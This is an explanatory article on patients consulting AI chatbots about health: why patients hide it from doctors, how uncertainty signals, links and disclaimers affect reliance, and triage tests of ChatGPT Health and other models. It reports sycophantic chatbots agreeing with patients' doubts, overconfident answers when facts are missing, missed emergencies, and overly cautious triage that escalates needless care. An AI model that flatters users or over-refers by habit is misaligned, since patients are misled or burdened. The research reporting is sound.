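Surveys give very different figures for how many people keep their AI use from their doctor. Zocdoc, which runs an appointment-booking service, commissioned a survey of 1,000 US patients and 1,000 healthcare providers. In the resulting report, *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors*, more than one in five patients had hidden their AI use. Phreesia, which sells software to medical practices, reports in *Your patients are asking AI about their symptoms* that 48% of people who use AI for health don't tell their doctor what the chatbot said. In the Polish survey, 82.5% of those who had used AI before a visit said they hadn't told a doctor about it.

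Some of this spread comes from differences in the questions. Hiding something is deliberate, whereas people may fail to tell a doctor because they forgot. Zocdoc's figure may also be closer to the Polish one than it looks. Only a little over a quarter of its patients had asked AI about their health, so if the one in five refers to all patients, most of the AI users had hidden it at some time. Wójcik and colleagues warn that they didn't confirm that a visit took place, so some people may have had no chance to tell a doctor. But among people who said they had never skipped a visit because of AI, the share who hadn't told a doctor was almost the same (82.7%).

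Chatbot users give much the same reasons as searchers did for not telling their doctors. In Poland, 87.9% of those who hadn't told a doctor feared a negative reaction and 72.7% didn't want to undermine the doctor's authority, while 30.4% said the doctor hadn't asked. Zocdoc's patients worried that their doctor would judge them (39%), disapprove (38%) or dismiss them (31%). Chatbot users don't seem clearly more secretive than searchers. *A mixed methods systematic review of the effects of patient online self-diagnosing* cites an Israeli survey in which 81% of respondents had never shown their doctor information from the internet.

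These figures give a rough idea of how much chatbot advice clinicians get to check. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about a physical problem and 58 later see a clinician, as in KFF's poll. If 48% of those 58 don't mention the chatbot's answer, as in Phreesia's survey, clinicians will hear about it from about 30 people. If only 11.9% tell a doctor, as in the Polish survey, the number falls to about 7. The surveys covered different people, so this is only an illustration. Clinicians can also correct a wrong idea without hearing about it, by examining the patient and explaining what they find.

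Hiding the source may do more harm when the source is a chatbot than when it is a web page. A doctor who hears that a patient has been reading the NHS website can guess roughly what it said. A chatbot's answer depends on what the patient typed, and many people leave out something important, as participants in the Oxford trial did. Cornelius James, an internist at the University of Michigan, told Zocdoc that doctors could use the patient's prompt to explain how a missing detail, such as a risk factor or a medication, might change the answer. Doctors can do this only if the patient tells them about the chatbot.

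### How clinicians react

In Zocdoc's survey, 77% of providers felt positively about patients using AI, and 60% would rather have patients consult AI than Google. Nearly eight in ten said that patients who have used AI tend to ask more thoughtful questions. But 83% had needed to correct misinformation from AI at least once, and 63% said that these patients need extra time in the visit to correct it. The 83% figure doesn't show how often patients bring misinformation. Zocdoc also has a commercial interest in the idea that AI leads people to book appointments.

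Patients don't always feel that clinicians welcome the information they bring. Wolters Kluwer's *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors* reports another company survey, this one from a publisher of medical reference tools. Among patients, 59% said the clinician had welcomed the AI information and engaged with it, 20% said the clinician had listened without fully engaging, and 19% said the clinician had acknowledged it and moved on. Only 10% of clinicians said they merely listen and acknowledge, and 3% said they steer the conversation elsewhere. Some clinicians may overrate how well they engage, or patients may take a busy doctor's short answer as a brush-off.

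Experiments on other kinds of adviser suggest that patients' fears have some basis. *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026) describes four experiments by Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira, each with roughly 180 to 300 adults. Participants in the first had experience advising people, while those in the other three imagined working in fields such as travel, finance and nutrition. All read that they had advised a client who also consulted either another human adviser or an AI. In every experiment, participants were less motivated to work with a client who had consulted an AI than with one who had consulted another human. They also judged the client who had consulted an AI less competent and less warm.

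In one version, described in Monash University's *Revealed*, participants imagined spending an hour helping a client plan a trip to North America. The client then booked through another travel agent, either human or AI, and came back months later for help with a new trip. Participants were less willing to spend time on the client who had booked with the AI, even though they had lost the sale in both cases. Spassova explains that advisers consider AI far inferior to themselves, so they feel insulted when a client puts them in the same category as AI. They reacted this way even if the client had used AI only for background information. *Consulting multiple advisors*, an earlier paper by Palmeira and Spassova, argued that advisers generally don't mind when clients consult other people.

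Doctors may react differently. They seldom lose a commission when a patient consults ChatGPT, and reading about an imaginary client is very different from treating someone they have known for years. Spassova nevertheless advises clients, for now, not to tell their advisers that they have consulted AI. Following that advice may be harmless when booking a holiday, but it would be dangerous for a patient who has changed a medication because of a chatbot's answer. In the Polish survey, 56 people said they had used AI and then stopped taking a medication without first consulting a doctor.

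Some doctors try to make it easier for patients to say that they have used AI. Adam Rodman, an internist in Boston, told Zocdoc that patients often say they learned something elsewhere when it came from AI, probably because they worry that he will be offended. He tells them that many doctors use AI too, and that he would rather know how it has shaped their thinking.

### Is a chatbot a rival to the doctor?

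Some patients already seem to use chatbots to check their doctors. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*, Jason Goldman, an internist in Florida, says that when he recommends something, patients sometimes reply that they will ask AI. His reaction is, "Then why are you here?" He has also had patients use chatbot conversations to justify stopping lifesaving cholesterol medication. *How generative AI in health care is changing patient expectations* (Stingl and Kaplan, 2026) describes friendlier exchanges. Stingl, a resident doctor at Stanford, has more than once heard a patient say it was reassuring that ChatGPT agreed with the doctor.

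A list of web pages was harder to use in this way. A searcher who doubted the doctor had to find a page that disagreed and then work out whether it applied to them. A chatbot gives an opinion on the patient's own case and can respond to each of the doctor's points the same evening. If it is sycophantic, it may well agree with the patient's doubts, as the AI did with Joe Riley, the leukaemia patient in the previous section. Patients may also prefer its manner. Stingl and Kaplan cite a 2023 study in which clinicians rated a chatbot's replies to patients' questions as better and more empathetic.

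In the Polish survey, 49.5% of people who used AI for health had questioned a doctor's diagnosis or recommendations after using it. There is no comparable figure for search, but the Swiss interviews show that some searchers also trusted what they found over their doctor. Questioning a doctor is sometimes right. InSight+ (2025) mentions a US mother who used ChatGPT to help identify her child's tethered cord syndrome, a spinal cord disorder, after consultations had missed it. The article also reports that AI has misclassified neurological symptoms and delayed treatment for a stroke.

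Whether a chatbot's advice competes with the doctor's depends on which one patients believe when the two disagree. The newly diagnosed patients interviewed for *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* mostly judged the chatbot by what their doctor had told them, trusting it more when the two agreed and less when they didn't. Korean psychiatrists reported nearly the opposite in *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*. Some of their patients checked the psychiatrist's advice against a chatbot or asked for medication the chatbot had recommended. Agreement sometimes strengthened trust in the psychiatrist, but disagreement could undermine the diagnosis, the treatment or the whole relationship.

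The specialty may explain part of this difference. A chatbot has little basis to dispute the scans and tissue samples behind a cancer diagnosis. But a psychiatric diagnosis rests largely on what the patient says, and the patient may have told the chatbot more than they told the psychiatrist. The psychiatrists may also have remembered their most difficult cases best.

Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes the university's experiment on mental health consultations, which also found that people's view of a doctor depended on whether an AI agreed. But the "doctor" was a chatbot playing a human, and the doctor, not the patient, asked for the AI's opinion.

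There is also a good case that chatbots prepare patients better than search did. In Tan and Goonawardene's review, cancer patients in Taiwan who had searched before an appointment found it easier to understand their doctors, including the jargon. In a US survey of 2,010 people, most said searching had made them more comfortable with what their healthcare provider told them. British patients who searched still had a very high level of trust in their doctors as their main source of information. A chatbot should be able to do more than search, because it can explain a diagnosis in plain words and answer follow-up questions. In Zocdoc's survey, 52% of patients said AI was most valuable for understanding what their doctor had already told them.

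One patient impressed a Korean psychiatrist by regularly summarising conversations with an AI and asking for a professional opinion on them, which made good use of a short appointment. Other patients discussed the same sort of clinical questions with a chatbot but used it to overrule their psychiatrist. The chatbot helped this patient because the patient brought its answers to the psychiatrist to judge. The benefit may be modest for most people, though. When Wójcik and colleagues asked AI users how well prepared they felt to talk to a doctor, the average answer was 3.19 out of 5.

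### When there is no doctor to ask

Some patients use a chatbot because they can't see a clinician, so its advice doesn't compete with a doctor's. In KFF's March poll, 32% of people who had used AI for health and had household incomes under $40,000 said a major reason was that they couldn't afford to see a provider, and about a quarter said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. If the chatbot's advice is misleading, they may have no clinician to correct it.

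Even patients with a doctor may consult a chatbot first. In the same poll, 28% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was that they got test results before they could discuss them with their provider. The doctor's explanation then comes second, and many people in the earlier experiments kept the first view they formed. Patients may also find it easier to go back to the chatbot afterwards. A Wisconsin woman quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients turn to ChatGPT as alternative to rushed, costly care* said ChatGPT "has all day for me".

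Free visits would let more people have their chatbot's advice checked, but they wouldn't be enough to make people mention it. Patients in Toronto and in the filmed British consultations didn't have to pay, and many still didn't tell their doctors about their searches. In the United States, lack of insurance may add to the problem. Murray and colleagues found that patients who thought their doctor felt challenged by what they had read were more likely to be uninsured. The people who find it hardest to get an appointment may therefore also be more likely to leave feeling that they shouldn't have spoken up.

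## How can an AI adviser show how far it should be trusted?

Many people who act on a chatbot's answer never discuss it with a clinician, so any sign that the answer is doubtful has to come from the chatbot. Designers have tried words of doubt, percentages, links, explanations and warnings. A good signal would lead people to follow fewer wrong answers without making them reject more right ones, but few of the signals researchers have tested do this.

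### What researchers proposed for search engines

White and Horvitz, who tracked people whose searches moved from headaches to brain tumours, wanted search engines to detect when someone was trying to make a diagnosis. The engine could then list possible illnesses in order of likelihood, show how common each is in different age groups, and explain which worrying possibilities could wait. Medical experts could prepare results by hand for the most popular symptom searches. White and Horvitz also suggested that ranking systems should stop treating worried people's clicks as a simple sign of relevance.

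Their survey gives some support for these ideas. Of the 198 people who had become more anxious after searching, 64% blamed pages that mentioned serious explanations, and 36% blamed pages that mentioned them with few or no harmless ones. Only 11% blamed the order of the results. But White and Horvitz didn't test whether any of their proposals would have calmed these people.

In a later study, *Interactions between Health Searchers and Search Engines*, Philipp and White (2014) examined the logs of about 190,000 people who had searched for headaches. Among people who typed the same words and got the same results, those who clicked on more alarming pages had searched for 19% more serious conditions in the previous month. The search engine also tended to give slightly more alarming results to people who had recently looked up serious conditions. Philipp and White suggested that search engines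 could adapt results to the searcher, promoting trusted pages that discuss a wide range of causes when someone shows signs of anxiety.

They didn't test this either, and they recognised that it could be dangerous, because the same search history could come from an anxious person or a sick one, and soothing results might delay the sick person's treatment. But alarming results didn't clearly lead people to see a doctor. People who got the most alarming results made 20% fewer searches for doctors and hospitals in the next hour than people who typed the same words and got the least alarming ones.

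A chatbot can easily do much of what White and Horvitz wanted, but it can also repeat the fault they found. If it lists tension, caffeine withdrawal and a brain tumour as causes of a headache without saying which is more likely, a worried reader learns no more about the odds than from a page of search results. It could instead say how rarely a headache means a tumour.

Those odds describe the illness, whereas most experiments have tested statements of the chatbot's confidence that its answer is right. For an anxious reader, that confidence can't replace the odds, because someone told "I'm 80% sure this is a tension headache" is left to imagine what the other 20% might be.

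### Calibration, and three kinds of confidence

An adviser is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a chatbot gives 100 answers with a stated confidence of 80%, about 80 should be right. If only 65 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Suppose it gives another 100 answers with a stated confidence of 60%, and 55 are right, a gap of 5 points. A common measure, expected calibration error, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 10 points.

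Good calibration alone doesn't tell people which answers to doubt. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time could say "80% sure" after every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but its users couldn't tell which answers were wrong. Its confidence also has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong, which researchers call discrimination. They often measure this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect.

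Readers can misjudge how confident a language model is in its answer. The model assigns a probability to the answer, which is its internal confidence, but readers judge its confidence from the wording, which may convey a quite different level. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the internal confidence of three models, all now old, with the confidence of people who read the models' answers to exam and trivia questions.

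On discrimination, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, while the readers scored only 59% to 60%. The models' internal confidence was therefore a useful guide to which answers were doubtful, but their usual explanations didn't convey it. Readers also overestimated how often the models got the exam questions right. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

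A model's internal confidence may also be a poor guide when a patient has left something out. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that language models stayed highly confident when clinical information was missing, and answered when they should have declined. Many people in the Oxford trial began with an incomplete description, and a chatbot given one could sound sure without good reason. Its confidence would have a better basis if it asked for the missing facts first.

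### Words of doubt

The phrasing of an answer strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". The phrases in between had less predictable effects. People relied on the answer 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% of the time when it began "I'm fairly sure it's", though few writers would expect much difference.

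Steyvers and colleagues also had the models begin their explanations with "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" wording. Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers' confidence was better calibrated, and readers were better at telling which answers were likely to be right.

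Yet the readers' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. They gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better one, at least for someone who knows little about the subject. The same is probably true for a patient who learns that a chatbot's diagnosis of a rash is uncertain. The patient also needs to know what would settle the question, such as a photograph, a test or an examination.

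Expressing doubt in the first person may work better than expressing it impersonally. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while "there is uncertainty, but..." had a weaker effect. Explaining the doubt may add little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI was very certain than when it wasn't (about 5.9 against 5.6 out of 7). Whether the AI explained its uncertainty, its verdict or nothing made no detectable difference to their confidence or to how much they said they relied on it.

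### Percentages and highlighted words

A percentage is less vague than "fairly sure", but it doesn't necessarily help people decide. Villavicencio and colleagues gave eight hard yes-or-no medical questions to 192 US graduates who didn't work in medicine. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, and half of these answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or the answer with its uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could open the links provided or search the web.

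| Uncertainty shown for | Followed the AI when it was wrong, % | Rejected the AI when it was right, % |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52 | 17 |
| The whole answer | 55 | 23 |
| Each step | 52 | 18 |
| Each word | 57 | 11 |

None of the displays clearly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Shading words made people agree with the AI significantly more often, so they rejected fewer right answers but also followed slightly more wrong ones. A single score for the whole answer seemed to make both errors slightly more common, though this could be chance. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences between groups.

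People also checked answers less when they saw the diagram. They opened a link for 32% of answers shown with it, compared with 56% of answers shown without uncertainty information, and they searched the web less. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. The scores behind it weren't very good, because language models often give high confidence scores to wrong answers, and the researchers deliberately left this fault in. The experiment therefore shows the effect of realistic scores from an old model, and well-calibrated scores might help more.

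Shading uncertain words also had mixed results in a trial with 400 people, summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). Participants solved logic problems from a law school entrance test and estimated quantities in pictures. Shading, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, and advice that only implied the answer each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment. But they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which suggests that people also rejected more good advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately.

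### Links, explanations and contradictions

Links to sources have worked better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Its answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

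| Theta's answer came with | Followed when wrong, % | Rejected when right, % |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78 | 33 |
| Explanation | 83 | 22 |
| Links | 68 | 27 |
| Explanation and links | 77 | 20 |

Links alone reduced both errors. Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. People followed an unusually high share of the wrong answers because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

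The best combination depends on how often the adviser is right. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would answer correctly about 74% of the time with explanations and links, and 69% with links alone. Links alone would be better only if the chatbot was right less than about 57% of the time. People might behave differently with a more accurate chatbot, but these estimates suggest that removing explanations to prevent overreliance could do more harm than good.

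Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Opening the source probably helped, although people who open sources may also be more careful in general. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. That did little harm in this experiment, since the sources were real and mostly accurate. But the pages that Google's AI overviews cite often don't support the claims in the overviews, so unopened links could make a bad answer look credible.

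Search has the same weakness. In the study by Pogacar and colleagues, the slant of the results swayed even students who opened no pages. An AI adviser might reach readers who never click by placing a short quotation from each source beside the claim it supports. This would need testing, because people who see a quotation could also think they have checked enough.

Paying close attention to sources doesn't guarantee that people will reject wrong advice either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians rated whether each source the model cited supported its answer. When they had been right on their own and the model was wrong, they still gave up their right answer about 35% of the time, though the margin of error is wide.

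Bink and colleagues tried to get people to check more by adding a chatbot that coached them in judging sources. People with the coach answered correctly somewhat more often than those who saw the wrong overview without it, but with about 87 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Those with the coach were also less likely to open any search result, so some may have used it instead of the sources.

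Explanations could help people spot mistakes. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find such contradictions and highlight them. The evidence for this is limited to three questions. None of the contradictions occurred in a right answer, so nobody knows whether highlighting them would also make people reject right answers.

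Most wrong explanations are internally consistent, and fluent ones can be persuasive. *The Decision to Verify* describes a study in which people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low, partly because its answers "made sense". It also cites research in which people kept rejecting correct AI predictions despite explanations, so explanations don't reliably stop people from trusting AI too little either.

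Contradictions between answers might be more revealing. The two people in the Oxford trial who got conflicting advice about similar headaches each saw only one reply. A chatbot could write several answers to the same question and warn the user if the answers conflicted. The warning would appear only in doubtful cases, and the user wouldn't have to spot the problem alone.

### Should people answer before they see the advice?

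Another approach is to make people commit to their own view before they see the advice. This gives them something to compare the advice with and may stop them from accepting the first thing they read. But it could also make them defend a bad guess.

In a study with visual reasoning puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people with the lowest confidence in their first answer adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those with the highest confidence. This makes sense if confident people are usually right. But in White and Horvitz's search experiments, people were often confident and wrong about medical treatments. Asking such people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's could make them less likely to correct their mistakes. This may have happened when most people kept their own choice after seeing Ada's better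 advice on symptoms.

The health experiments described earlier asked either everyone or nobody to answer first, so they can't show what difference answering first makes. Related devices, called cognitive forcing functions, interrupt people and make them think before they accept an AI's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several of these in AI-assisted writing. Underreliance, which means doubting or correcting sound output, was most common among people without a forcing function and least common among people prompted to consider assumptions, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. Most of the differences in overreliance weren't significant either.

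Another risk is that a sycophantic chatbot may agree with whatever view the user commits to. It would be safer to let users write down their view where the chatbot can't see it until it has answered.

### Do disclaimers work?

Standard disclaimers have become rare in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions based on common searches to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted answers with an explicit statement that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models.

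The fall may be less steep than it looks, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022. Sharma and colleagues also didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so an answer without one could still have told the user to get help. They accessed the models through developers' interfaces, so they would have missed any notice on a chatbot's website, such as "AI can make mistakes". Companies have since replaced all the models tested, and newer ones may behave differently.

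Disclaimers were also less common where a mistake would do the most harm. Across all the models, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about managing symptoms and 12.6% of those about mental health, but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting disclaimers seems a better idea than putting one in every answer. If the same sentence follows every answer, it can make people more suspicious of all of them, but it can't help them work out which ones to doubt.

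A more detailed warning has a similar problem. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to see either a generic disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of language models. Some cards covered general risks and others focused on health, with or without an explanation of how the models work. Everyone then read sample conversations about topics such as diabetes and loneliness.

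The cards reduced trust in AI health information by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and cards about health reduced it further. But they didn't make people more confident overall about deciding when to rely on AI. People who knew more about AI felt more confident after seeing the cards than similar people who saw only the disclaimer, while people less inclined to analytical thinking felt less confident. The cards didn't change people's preference for a chatbot over a search engine for emotional companionship.

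Some of the loss of trust may be welcome, because people who knew least about AI started out trusting it most, and the cards narrowed this gap. But Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes, so it isn't clear whether the cards would have led anyone to reject a wrong answer or a right one. Everyone who didn't see the cards saw the generic disclaimer, so the experiment can't show whether that disclaimer is better than nothing. The disclaimer in the trial with logic problems changed behaviour in some cases but didn't generally improve appropriate reliance.

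### Does hedging make people discard good advice?

The main objection to hedging is that people may ignore advice that would have helped them. Saying "I'm not sure, maybe it's" cuts reliance to 4%, so a chatbot that said it in every answer would be almost useless, however good the answers were. The usual reply is that a chatbot should express doubt only when it has reason to.

An invented example shows what this could achieve. A chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong. Its user follows 70% of the answers that sound sure and 20% of those that sound doubtful. In the last row, the chatbot hedges on its 20 least certain answers, which include 6 of the 10 wrong ones.

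| When the chatbot hedges | Right answers followed (of 90) | Wrong answers followed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 63 | 7 |
| Always | 18 | 2 |
| On its 20 least certain answers | 56 | 4 |

Hedging selectively is far better than always hedging, but compared with never hedging, the user loses seven right answers while avoiding three wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the answers were about. It would be if the wrong ones recommended a dangerous dose and the right ones concerned vitamins for a cold, but not if the user ignored correct advice to go to hospital because the chatbot sounded unsure.

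A chatbot can partly avoid this problem by saying exactly what it is unsure about. It may be unable to tell whether chest pain comes from the heart or the stomach and still be sure that the person should go to hospital now. If it opens with "I'm not sure", the person may think it is also unsure about the hospital. It could instead say plainly that the pain needs urgent attention, and then add that only tests can show the cause.

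## When should an AI adviser send someone to a clinician?

Sending someone with chest pain to hospital can be right even if heartburn is the more likely cause, because missing a heart attack would be much worse than an unnecessary trip. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) takes a simple rule for weighing these mistakes from decision theory and applies it to emergency triage.

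### The referral threshold

Let p be the chance that a person needs urgent care, L the cost of missing that need, and C the cost of a needless visit. Referring the person has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, since the visit will be needless with probability 1 − p. Not referring them has an expected cost of p × L. Referring is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

refer when p > C ÷ (C + L)

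The threshold is 1 in 100 (1%) if a missed emergency is 99 times as bad as a needless visit, and 1 in 11 (about 9%) if it is 10 times as bad.

The same rule applies to less urgent care. By the earlier calculation, about 1 in 4,300 people with a headache has a brain tumour. Sending all of them to a doctor for that reason alone would be justified only if missing a tumour were at least about 4,300 times as bad as a needless appointment.

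Yamin and colleagues argue that no single ratio for weighing missed cases against needless visits is right for everyone. An anxious parent and the staff of a crowded emergency department may reasonably want different ratios, and a needless visit costs an uninsured person much more than an insured one. A chatbot's triage advice implies a ratio even if the chatbot doesn't state one, and users may not agree with that ratio.

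### The ChatGPT Health test

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets US users connect their medical records. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published an independent test of it the following month. They wrote the test around 60 vignettes from clinicians, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race, sex and obstacles to getting care. For each version, ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

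*CARE-Bench* reports that ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 51.6% of the clear emergencies and more urgent care than needed in 64.8% of the cases suited to home care. The missed emergencies included diabetic ketoacidosis and impending respiratory failure. In one case, according to DHInsights (2026), ChatGPT Health described the signs of early respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait. Ramaswamy told Digital Health (*ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*) that the tool did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions.

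Suppose 1,000 people ask for advice, of whom 20 have an emergency and 980 can safely stay at home. At these rates, ChatGPT Health would recommend less urgent care than needed for about 10 of the 20, and more urgent care than needed for about 635 of the 980. The mix of users is invented, and real emergencies may be easier or harder to recognise than those in the test.

These figures come from two different decisions, so it would be misleading to read them as worse than a coin toss. In most of the overtriage, ChatGPT Health sent people to a doctor when they could have stayed at home. When it undertriaged emergencies, it recommended a doctor's appointment instead of the emergency department. Yamin and colleagues calculate that it sent only about 10% of non-emergency cases to the emergency department. It seems to have recommended an appointment too readily, to people who needed less care as well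 as to people who needed more.

### Was the test fair?

In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, Riddle (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the test of ChatGPT Health didn't represent how people use ChatGPT. The prompts told ChatGPT Health to answer with a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and not ask questions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined where the 51.6% came from in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The figure represents 33 errors in 64 answers, all to versions of four vignettes. Two vignettes described asthma attacks and two described diabetic ketoacidosis. Of the 32 answers about asthma, 28 were errors, compared with 5 of the 32 about ketoacidosis. A clinician who reviewed the cases for the study didn't agree that the asthma patient, who could still speak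 in full sentences, clearly needed the emergency department.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave the 60 original vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing how the patient wrote and how the model had to answer.

| Patient's message | Model's answer | Emergencies undertriaged, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | A letter | 17 |
| Original wording | Free text | 35 |
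| Rewritten as a patient might write it | Free text | 50 |
| Rewritten as a patient might write it | A letter | 21 |

The rate was three times as high in the worst format as in the best, although the medical facts were the same. Every error in the rewritten free-text cases was advice to get care that day, which the scoring counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". For one ketoacidosis case, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The reviewing clinician thought this advice was appropriate. It is much better than telling the patient to see a doctor within two days, but it depends on the patient reading past the first instruction.

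In an earlier version of their paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues attributed the missed emergencies to the test's format rather than the models. They have since narrowed that claim because the models wrote a new answer for each format, so the advice may have changed along with the scoring. They also couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region. Their results still make 51.6% a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe.

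### Why a lower threshold isn't enough

If a chatbot estimated each of the 1,000 users' chance of having an emergency and referred everyone at 10% or above, it might refer 16 of the 20 people with emergencies and 100 of the other 980. Lowering the threshold to 1% might catch 19 of the emergencies, but it would also refer 400 people who could have stayed at home. The chatbot would refer everyone with an estimate between 1% and 10% because it couldn't distinguish the 3 additional emergencies from the 300 other people in that range.

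To reduce both errors, the chatbot has to give higher estimates to people with emergencies and lower ones to people without. This requires better discrimination, which for triage is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen non-emergency.

Yamin and colleagues asked newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, how likely each patient in the Mount Sinai vignettes was to need emergency care. Discrimination, or how well the estimates separated emergencies from other cases, was between 95% and 99%. The researchers separately asked for a decision, without saying how to weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary visits. The GPT-5.4, Claude and DeepSeek models shown in their main comparison caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other cases to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of emergencies.

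They then told the models how much worse a missed emergency was than a needless referral. GPT-5-mini, the small model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, caught roughly 50% more emergencies when told that missing one was five or ten times worse, with no increase in needless referrals. A lower threshold for referral can't fully explain this, because that alone would normally have increased needless referrals too. Yamin and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health may not have applied any single threshold consistently.

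These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the 64 emergencies were again 16 versions each of four vignettes. In a larger set that also counted borderline cases as emergencies, discrimination fell to between 88% and 94%. Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, so a stated 1% may not mean a 1% chance. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing each model's threshold by testing it on cases that clinicians have already reviewed.

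### Psychiatric emergencies

Psychiatric triage relies less on measurements and more on what people say. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 112 invented cases, from routine worries to immediate danger. The models underestimated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Of their 786 errors across all urgency levels, 763 (97%) were too cautious. They did worst on cases that needed assessment within a week, getting about 20% right and usually recommending earlier assessment.

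Some of the missed emergencies didn't involve a threat of suicide or violence. In one, a severely depressed single parent could no longer care for three young children, who weren't getting enough food. One model gave the danger to the children less weight because the parent had no active intention of self-harm. The models' stated confidence was high in all 23 of these errors, so a user would have had no warning.

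Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to overtriage more. All the models ranked the cases in a similar order of urgency and differed mainly in where they put the boundaries between levels. When the researchers fitted a correction to each model's boundaries and tested it on new wordings of the same cases, average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%, and no model caught fewer emergencies. This is possible despite the trade-off because moving the boundary between "this week" and "within 48 hours" can correct many needless escalations without changing who goes to the emergency department. It may, however, delay some people who should be seen within 48 hours.

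The messages in this test contained every relevant fact and were typically more than 500 words long. Frightened or confused people may write much less, so results in practice could be worse than 5.5%. Two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time, so some of the models' "errors" at the middle levels may be reasonable judgements. Some of the researchers, and some of Yamin's colleagues, work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health chatbot.

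### When to ask before referring

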